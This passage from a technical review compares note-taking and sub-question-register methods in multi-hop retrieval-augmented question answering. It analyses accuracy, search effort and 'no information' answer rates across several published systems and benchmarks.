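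Notes helped other search methods less consistently on the same news articles. They raised IRCoT's accuracy by 17.6 points with GPT-4o-mini but left it unchanged with Llama. With FLARE, which searches when the model assigns low probability to its next words, accuracy changed by less than a point for either model.

Maheshwary and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.6 points across three search methods, but that figure matches the gain in judged accuracy for ReAct alone. The same calculation gives 12.1 points for IRCoT and 7.1 for FLARE, so the average across all three is 11.6.

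### Copied sentences and gap lists

Li, Zou and colleagues compared S2G-RAG, which keeps copied sentences and a gap list, with SIM-RAG, in which a trained critic decides whether to accept the current answer or search again. With both systems using Llama 3 8B to answer and BM25 to retrieve, S2G-RAG's exact match was 10.6 points higher on HotpotQA (43.3% against 32.7%) and 7.6 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (41.7% against 34.1%). On TriviaQA, where one article is often enough, the lead was only 1.3 points.

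Removing the copied sentences and keeping the full passages lowered HotpotQA exact match to 39.5%. That version still beat SIM-RAG by 6.8 points, so the copied sentences explain only about a third of the lead. The comparison of different ways to shorten the passages is more revealing:

| What the system keeps after each search | Share of retrieved words kept | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | 35% | 43.3% |
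| Sentences selected by RECOMP, an earlier compression method | 49% | 41.4% |
| Full passages | 100% | 39.5% |
| Summary written by a language model | 38% | 36.9% |
| Summary written by RECOMP | 19% | 34.9% |

Copying sentences into the notes helped, but written summaries were worse than no notes. The summaries were slightly longer than the copied sentences, so length can't fully explain the difference. Rewriting probably lost or altered details that the answer needed. A stronger model might write better summaries, but Li, Zou and colleagues ran these comparisons only with Llama 3 8B.

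The judge that writes the gap list seems much more important, since exact match fell by 15.8 points to 27.5% without it. But removing the judge also removes the stopping rule and the source of new queries. S2G-RAG searches with the original question when it has no gap to search for, and because it skips articles it has already found, it would move further down the same list of results. *ReSCORE* found that this recovers almost none of the missing passages. The drop is therefore probably due more to losing a targeted second search than to no longer writing down the gap.

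Some of the baselines in the S2G-RAG paper look weak. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model had an exact match of 26.4% with no search and 10.6% after one embedding search. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one search raised the exact match of a similar Llama model on that benchmark from 28.2% to 32.0%. Comparisons within S2G-RAG are therefore more reliable evidence than its lead over older systems.

Keeping copied sentences instead of full passages also cut S2G-RAG's time per question from 1.96 to 1.61 seconds. A single search took 0.38 seconds. Allowing more searches raised F1 quickly at first and then made little difference, much as it did for DeepNote.

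### Perfect evidence and extra reasoning

On their chemistry questions, Astaraki and colleagues compared iterative search, which keeps running partial answers, with giving each model all the gold passages at once. If notes and repeated searches helped only by finding more evidence, iterative search couldn't beat a system that had all the evidence from the start.

All eleven models were most accurate with iterative search. Average accuracy was 37.2% with no text, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with iterative search. The gain over the gold passages ranged from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 for GPT-4o. The number of questions that all eleven models got wrong was 73 with the gold passages and 21 with iterative search.

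This looks like strong evidence for working in stages with a running note. However, the models without built-in reasoning had answered almost immediately when they got the gold passages. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens in that test and 449 in the iterative one. Astaraki and colleagues therefore added a control in which three model configurations received the same gold passages but had to reason step by step before answering:

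| Model | Gold passages | Gold passages with reasoning | Iterative search | Tokens written with gold passages and reasoning | Tokens written in iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 262 | 449 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 910 | 715 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 2,134 | 4,309 |

When the models reasoned over the gold passages, GPT-4o's deficit relative to iterative search fell from 25.6 points to 3.9, and the deficit for the two Claude configurations fell to about 3 points. So 78 to 85% of the apparent advantage of iterative search came from letting the model reason.

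The remaining 3 to 4 points are harder to explain. They appear in all three configurations, and Claude without thinking did better in the iterative system despite writing less, so the amount of text alone isn't the cause. The partial answers may have helped by narrowing each step. Or the searches may have found useful text that the gold passages lacked, since the iterative system could retrieve up to 50 passages. Telling these explanations apart would require testing an iterative system without partial answers, which Astaraki and colleagues did not do.

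The averages also hide some losses. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only in the iterative system, having failed them both with no text and with the gold passages. But it also failed about 11% of the questions in the iterative system despite answering them correctly with the gold passages, which offset most of the gain.

### Stopping too early and spoiled answers

Keeping a partial answer doesn't ensure that a model continues until the chain is complete. Astaraki and colleagues counted a run as stopping too early if it used fewer searches than the question had hops and its evidence was inadequate. Accuracy was 61.5% in these runs, compared with 74.2% in runs that stopped at a suitable point. Continuing after the evidence was sufficient took more time but barely lowered accuracy (73.2%). These figures cover only questions that the model had failed to answer correctly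 when given no text. Early stopping may not cause the whole difference, because the definition selects runs with poor evidence.

When a model stops searching can matter a great deal, as GPT-5's results show. GPT-5 was 15.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o with the gold passages but 1.1 points less accurate in the iterative system, where it often answered after a single search, even on questions with three or four hops. Among questions that each model had failed with the gold passages, GPT-5's answers after one search were right about 64% of the time, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly answered early on questions with fewer hops.

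Searching can also spoil an answer the model already knew. After iterative search, models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses, and models' answers can vary by chance between runs. Even if retrieval caused all these errors, it would have spoiled the answers to only about 2.5% of all questions, far fewer than it helped the models answer.

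### Newer models and longer searches

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test on newer models. It used Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, two large open-weight models that can take prompts of 200,000 tokens or more. The questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web; BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed text collection; and xbench-DeepSearch, another web-search test. One question can take dozens of searches.

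Xia and colleagues started with a plain ReAct agent that kept everything in its prompt, and compared it with agents that summarized or deleted older material. They ran each test five times. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, the number of tool calls there (mainly searches and page visits), and average accuracy on all three benchmarks:

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls | Qwen3.5, average | GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls | GLM-4.7, average |
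|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.0% | 14.8 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 15.5 | 51.8% |
| A summary, written when the prompt gets too long | 74.5% | 68.8 | 59.3% | 74.4% | 38.8 | 60.4% |
| A summary, written every ten turns | 76.2% | 26.2 | 60.7% | 73.2% | 42.2 | 58.2% |
| Only the latest result, once the prompt gets too long | 76.3% | 21.0 | 60.3% | 77.2% | 20.6 | 59.5% |
| Results from the last three turns | 78.3% | 30.2 | 60.1% | 80.2% | 28.2 | 59.9% |
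| The last three turns, plus a summary when needed | 79.3% | 30.0 | 62.9% | 79.1% | 28.5 | 60.2% |
| Reports from sub-agents | 78.7% | 44.4 | 64.9% | 71.2% | 33.9 | 57.5% |

Summaries clearly beat keeping everything, but deleting old results worked about as well. On BrowseComp-Plus, deletion was more accurate than either kind of summary with both models, and deleting all but the latest result also used fewer tool calls. This is strong evidence that most of the gain doesn't require summaries.

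Adding summaries to the agent that keeps the last three turns comes closest to testing notes at equal effort. Across the two models and three benchmarks, the summaries raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points and tool calls by about 3%. The accuracy gain was largest on BrowseComp, at 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 and 2.6 for GLM-4.7. It was close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because the agent summarized only when its prompt reached 96,000 tokens, and deleting old results would often have kept the prompt below that limit.

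These deletions removed search results but apparently left the agent's own reasoning in the prompt. That reasoning could still hold names and partial findings, so it may have worked as an informal note. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that deletes more. When its prompt gets too long, the agent keeps only the question and a short task description, then starts again. This raised its score on BrowseComp from 47.0% to 57.6%, and on a Chinese version of the test from 57.6% to 67.1%. A fresh start can evidently help even when the agent keeps none of its findings, although the paper doesn't compare it with a restart from good notes.

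Xia and colleagues conclude that these methods work mainly by getting the agent to search for longer. The agent is more likely to stop when its prompt is full of failed searches, so shortening the prompt leads to more searching. The technical report for another open-weight model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Accuracy rose with the number of steps on 200 BrowseComp questions, and the report describes prompt management as a way to turn extra computation into better results.

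Xia and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent several times on each question, discarded runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and combined the remaining answers. This matched or beat the prompt-shortening methods with the same number of tool calls on benchmarks where agents gave up or guessed less often. With Qwen3.5, majority voting over the filtered runs reached 80.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the best single-run method in the table.

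The results for sub-agents suggest that the best method depends on the model. The main agent gives sub-agents parts of the task and receives only short reports, which work much like notes. This design had the highest average with Qwen3.5 but was the worst of the shortening methods with GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models work as agents.

### How far the older results carry over

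The benefit of searching more than once probably carries over to stronger models. DeepNote beat a single search on MuSiQue by 6.7 points with Qwen2.5 7B and by 17.4 points with the stronger Llama 70B. A stronger model can write better queries, but it still can't search for a bridge entity it hasn't identified. The lead may eventually narrow on HotpotQA, because newer models can answer more of its questions from memory.

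The benefit of compressing text is less likely to carry over to questions that need only a few searches. The models that NotesWriting helped had prompt limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. A few searches that each return five paragraphs produce far less text than newer models can take. Compression still matters in searches that run for dozens of steps, but there summarizing text and deleting it give similar gains.

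Whether better models would take better notes is hardest to predict. An 8B model from 2024 wrote the summaries that lowered S2G-RAG's accuracy, and a current model should lose fewer details. But a current model would also be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, which would leave less for the notes to fix.

There seem to be no ablations of notes with 2026 models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. There is also little evidence on the strongest commercial models. Xia and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because these models usually hide the reasoning that the study needed to examine, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

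## Do iterative notes reduce "no information" answers?

Notes could reduce "no information" answers by helping a system find the missing fact, or increase them by listing what is still missing, which gives the model a reason to decline. In the most direct experiment so far, by Wei and colleagues, a search agent that kept a list of open sub-questions gave 30 to 34 more "no information" answers per 1,000 questions than the same agent without the list.

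### Two opposing effects

In DeepNote's run on the Neighbors question, the first note led it to Raymond Carver's birthplace. The last note, which DeepNote discarded, described the birthplace as missing and would probably have led to a refusal.

Some systems deliberately use recorded gaps to decide when to declare failure. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes one that makes a final check if gaps remain after its last allowed search. The system declares failure if key parts of the question lack support, new passages mostly don't help, and repeated rounds lead to the same dead ends.

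Let m be the share of questions for which the system lacks some of the evidence. Let a be the chance that it declines one of those questions, and b the chance that it declines one for which it has everything. The overall share of "no information" answers is then

$$A = m\,a + (1 - m)\,b$$

Iterative notes should reduce the share of questions for which the system lacks full evidence, but they may make it answer "no information" more often on the questions that remain. Suppose that the share of questions without full evidence falls from 60% to 45%, and the rate of "no information" answers to those questions rises from 15% to 25%. If the rate for questions with full evidence stays at 2%, the overall share of "no information" answers rises from 9.8% to 12.4%, even though the system now has full evidence for 55% of questions instead of 40%.

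### What a proper test would count

A fair test would run a system with and without notes on the same questions, give both versions the same amount of searching, and record what happens to each question:

| Without notes | With notes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "No information" | Right | The notes recovered an answer |
| "No information" | Wrong | The notes replaced a refusal with an error |
| "No information" | "No information" | No change |
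| Right | "No information" | The notes lost an answer |
| Wrong | "No information" | The notes removed an error but did not supply the answer |

With R for right, W for wrong and N for "no information", the change in the total is

$$\Delta N = (n_{R \to N} + n_{W \to N}) - (n_{N \to R} + n_{N \to W})$$

The total alone says little. If it falls from 40 to 20, the notes may have recovered 20 answers or produced 20 new errors.

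The test should also include some unanswerable questions, for which a refusal is correct. It should run the version without notes twice, because some answers change by chance when an agent is rerun.

### A register of open sub-questions

Wei and colleagues' system, ExecutionRAG, adds what they call a requirement register to a search agent. The register lists the sub-questions that the answer depends on. Each entry has a short evidence note, a list of supporting passages and one of four states:

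| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The sub-question is open, but the agent is not working on it |
| Active | The sub-question is open and guides the next search |
| Resolved | The model judges that the evidence answers it |
| Retired | The model has dropped it for a stated reason, such as contrary evidence |

The agent first searches with the original question, and the model writes the register after reading the results. Each later query combines the original question, one open sub-question and its evidence note. The model then updates the register, and the agent receives only the entries that changed. The agent answers once no sub-question is open, or after 15 rounds.

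A program outside the model enforces two bookkeeping rules. Write Sₜ for the register after round t, and Pᵢ for the passages listed under sub-question i:

$$\text{items}(S_t) \supseteq \text{items}(S_{t-1}) \setminus \text{retired}(S_t)$$

$$P_i^{(t)} = P_i^{(t-1)} \cup \Delta P_i^{(t)}$$

Under the first rule, a sub-question can't disappear unless the model explicitly retires it. Under the second, the program only adds to the list of supporting passages. DeepNote has no such protection for its notes. Even with these rules, the model can still rewrite an evidence note badly or mark a sub-question as resolved too soon.

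Retiring a sub-question helped the model recover from a wrong assumption on one MuSiQue question, which asks when the birthplace of the performer of *Ah Via Musicom* became the capital of the state Knowles is from. The model took Knowles to be Beyoncé, from Texas, and wrongly assumed that the performer was born in Houston, so its first sub-question was when Houston became the capital. When a passage named Austin as the capital, the model retired that sub-question and looked up the performer, Eric Johnson. He was born in Austin, so the answer was 1839. The agent without a register answered 1836.

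### The results in counts

The agent without a register comes from *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It can search by keyword or by meaning and open a passage to read it in full. Wei and colleagues ran both agents on the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using GPT-4o-mini and the same search tools and collection for each. They repeated the comparison with two embedding models, MiniLM and Qwen3.

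They report "no information" answers as shares of each agent's errors. The share rose from 6.5% to 13.1% with MiniLM and from 12.0% to 17.3% with Qwen3. The two agents made different numbers of errors, so counts are easier to compare. The first row below is calculated by subtraction:

| Outcome | MiniLM, no register | MiniLM, register | Qwen3, no register | Qwen3, register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
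| Right | 449 | 467 | 423 | 428 |
| "No information" | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Missing passage | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Judged wrong despite containing the gold answer | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |

"No information" answers nearly doubled with MiniLM and rose by 43% with Qwen3. These increases are at least 3.3 and 2.3 standard errors, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain either one.

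Wei and colleagues don't report what happened to each question, but their totals imply that, of the 70 questions the register agent declined with MiniLM, the plain agent also declined at most 36. It must therefore have answered at least 34 of them, rightly or wrongly.

The register turned at least one refusal into a right answer. One four-hop question was about the day of a feast in the city that is home to the only music company larger than the record label of *Vilaiyaadu Mankatha*. The plain agent searched for "feast", "city" and "day" before identifying the city. After 13 rounds and 19 passages, it replied that the feast was "not explicitly mentioned". The register agent recorded Universal Music Group as the company and then Santa Monica as the city, searched for the feast there, and answered May 4 after six rounds and three passages.

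Accuracy alone may understate the register's usefulness. With MiniLM, the register produced 18 more right answers and 52 fewer wrong ones, because many errors became refusals. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero, the register gains 70 points with MiniLM and 40 with Qwen3.

### Two-hop and longer questions

Wei and colleagues also give percentages for each number of hops. They are precise enough to recover the counts, to within a question or two:

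| Questions | Right, without → with register | "No information" | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 2 hops | 251 → 292 | 20 → 32 | 247 → 194 |
| MiniLM, 3 or 4 hops | 198 → 175 | 16 → 38 | 268 → 269 |
| Qwen3, 2 hops | 237 → 264 | 39 → 45 | 242 → 209 |
| Qwen3, 3 or 4 hops | 186 → 164 | 30 → 54 | 266 → 264 |

On two-hop questions, the register clearly helped. On longer ones, right answers fell by 22 or 23 and refusals rose by 22 or 24, while the number of wrong answers hardly changed. On net, refusals replaced right answers, but some individual questions may have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to "no information".

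This is surprising, because Wei and colleagues say that a register helps most when the agent has to track evidence over several steps. One possible reason for the opposite result is that longer questions have more sub-questions, so the agent is more likely to run out of rounds before resolving them all.

However, the MiniLM figures for longer questions are doubtful, because the paper's separate accuracy table implies 208 right answers with the register, not 175. That would turn the loss into a small gain. The Qwen3 figures don't have this conflict.

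### Whether the register found the missing passages

Missing-passage errors fell by 148 with MiniLM and by 109 with Qwen3. Wei and colleagues treat this as their main result, and as evidence that the plain agent never searched for many passages its retriever could have found. But correct answers rose by only 18 and 5, respectively. They conclude that the difficulty has moved from finding evidence to judging whether it is sufficient.

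Some of the fall may come from how the errors were labelled. When the plain agent answers too early, with a gold passage still missing, the error counts as a missing passage. The same error by the register agent counts as a reasoning error if the model had already marked the question as sufficiently answered. The plain agent has no register in which to mark this, so it can't receive that label.

To estimate the effect of premature answers, suppose the register agent made as many genuine reasoning errors as the plain agent, 52 with MiniLM and 45 with Qwen3. The other 86 and 76 errors counted as reasoning errors would then be premature answers. Moving them back to the missing-passage group would reduce that group's fall from 148 to 62 with MiniLM and from 109 to 33 with Qwen3.

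Wei and colleagues label refusals before checking for missing passages, so an agent that declines to answer instead of guessing can also lower the missing-passage count without finding anything new. If passages were also missing for the 34 and 30 additional refusals, the falls in that count shrink further, to 28 and 3.

In the most extreme case, where every reasoning error by the register agent was a premature answer, its missing-passage total with Qwen3 would be 395, slightly more than the plain agent's 383.

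Recall of gold passages over all 1,000 questions would settle the question, because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the errors. Wei and colleagues define this measure and say their explanation predicts better recall, but they don't report a value.

They acknowledge the uneven labels, but attribute part of the rise in reasoning errors to the register exposing premature answers that would otherwise go unnoticed. That is a fair defense of the register agent's reasoning, but it also implies that some of the plain agent's missing-passage errors would have had a different label if it had kept a register.

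Other results suggest that the register does improve the search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, judged accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with MiniLM, although both agents retrieved about the same amount of text. Wei and colleagues sorted errors by cause only on MuSiQue, so it's unclear how refusals changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Errors that don't add up

With MiniLM, the register agent's reported accuracy of 50.2% implies 498 errors, but the error analysis covers 533. The other three error totals match their reported accuracies.

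Wei and colleagues mention the difference in an appendix. They say the totals come from a separate pass for the failure analysis, and the larger total makes the reported reduction "if anything conservative". They don't explain the source of the 35 extra errors, about 33 of which are on three- and four-hop questions.

If the error analysis is right, the full register system's accuracy was 46.7%, and its lead over the plain agent shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8. It would also have scored lower than two simplified versions, one that wrote its register without an initial search (48.7%) and one that never updated its register (48.3%).

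The "conservative" argument holds for missing passages because extra errors can only add to the register agent's count, but they could exaggerate the rise in refusals. If refusals were as common among the 35 extra errors as among the rest, removing those errors would lower the refusal count only from 70 to about 65. The rise would disappear only if nearly all 35 were refusals, and even then the Qwen3 result would not change.

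### Other reasons for the rise in refusals

The wording of the prompts may have caused some of the extra refusals. Wei and colleagues tell the register agent to state any remaining uncertainty if the evidence is insufficient, and they repeat this when it runs out of searches. In their original prompt, Du and colleagues tell the plain agent to avoid speculation but don't ask it to state what is uncertain. When its searches run out, they just tell it to answer the question. Wei and colleagues print only the register agent's prompts, so it's unclear which wording the plain agent received. Testing the plain agent with both wordings would show how much the wording matters.

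The definition of a refusal also varies within the paper. In one appendix, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "unable to find" or "not found". Another appendix also includes answers the agent has to give after using up its text allowance, some of which could be definite but wrong. The count also excludes refusals that mention the gold answer, because the paper groups them with answers judged wrong despite containing it.

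The two agents had the same kind of search tools, but the register agent retrieved more text and cost more. On MuSiQue with MiniLM, it retrieved 7,161 tokens per question, compared with 5,015 for the plain agent, and cost $0.0064 instead of $0.0034. That is about $3 more per 1,000 questions, for 18 more right answers and 34 more refusals. With Qwen3, the register agent retrieved 16% more text and cost about twice as much. A plain agent with the same budget might also have found more evidence, so the comparison does not fully isolate the register's effect.

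### Chain-of-Note and learning to decline

Before iterative systems became common, *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write a note on each retrieved document and then either answer or reply "unknown". GPT-4 wrote the 10,000 training examples. In some, the documents contained the answer, and in others they provided only useful background. In a third kind, the documents were irrelevant and the model didn't know the answer, so the correct reply was "unknown".

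They tested refusals on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, using questions from after the model's training. A version trained without notes served as the comparison:

| Llama 2 7B | Exact match | Refused | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 15.6% | 6.1% | 78.3% |
| With notes | 13.7% | 15.0% | 71.3% |

The refusal rate rose by 8.9 points, although the paper's text puts the improvement at more than 10.5 and doesn't explain the difference.

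Yu and colleagues interpret the rise as a better ability to recognize unfamiliar questions, but the exact-match scores don't support this very well. Of the questions the model answered, it got 16.6% right without notes and 16.1% with them. Refusing the extra questions at random would have had about the same effect. Exact match is a strict measure, and F1 rose from 19.9 to 20.3, so the notes may have helped a little more than the exact-match scores suggest.

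The model may also have refused more because its training examples included "unknown" as an answer. The experiment shows that training a model to take notes can make it refuse more often, but it ran only one search per question, so it can't show how many refusals a second search would have prevented.

### More searching without notes

Extra searching on its own seems to make models decline less. In DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark, allowing up to three searches instead of one reduced correct refusals by about 30 on the 300 unanswerable questions. On the 700 answerable questions, it reduced refusals by only about four, from 2.7% to 2.1%, based on averaging Thakur and colleagues' results for each configuration.

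*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct refusals on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. With OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while correct refusals kept falling as the search limit rose to 19.

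Wei and colleagues' register increased "no information" answers, even though both of their agents could already search many times. The register may counteract the tendency of long searches to end in a guess. Wei and colleagues used only answerable questions. Testing a register on MuSiQue's unanswerable questions would show whether it adds justified refusals as well as unhelpful ones.

### How rarely papers report refusals

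Few papers report how often a note-taking system answers "no information", and fewer show how notes change that rate. The main results for Wang and colleagues' DeepNote and Li and colleagues' S2G-RAG on these benchmarks are accuracy, exact match and F1, which don't separate refusals from wrong guesses.

*FAIR-RAG* (2025) tested one to four rounds of searching and had a language model rank the answers. On multi-hop questions, the highest-ranked answers generally came after two or three rounds. These rankings don't show whether refusals became less common, because a better rank could mean that a right answer replaced either a refusal or an error.

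The word "unanswered" can also mislead, because Astaraki and colleagues appear to use it for chemistry questions that none of the eleven models answered correctly, whether they gave a wrong answer or declined to answer.

Du and colleagues report refusals for a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, but only for the agent without a register. They read its first 100 errors on each of two benchmarks and found that it had given up in 3 of them on MuSiQue and 33 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The second figure looks high mainly because the agent made few errors on that benchmark. Its accuracy was 74.1% on MuSiQue and 89.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so if those 100 errors were typical, it gave up on about 0.8% and 3.4% of all questions. On MuSiQue, a register could therefore recover very few refusals, though it could still add many new ones.
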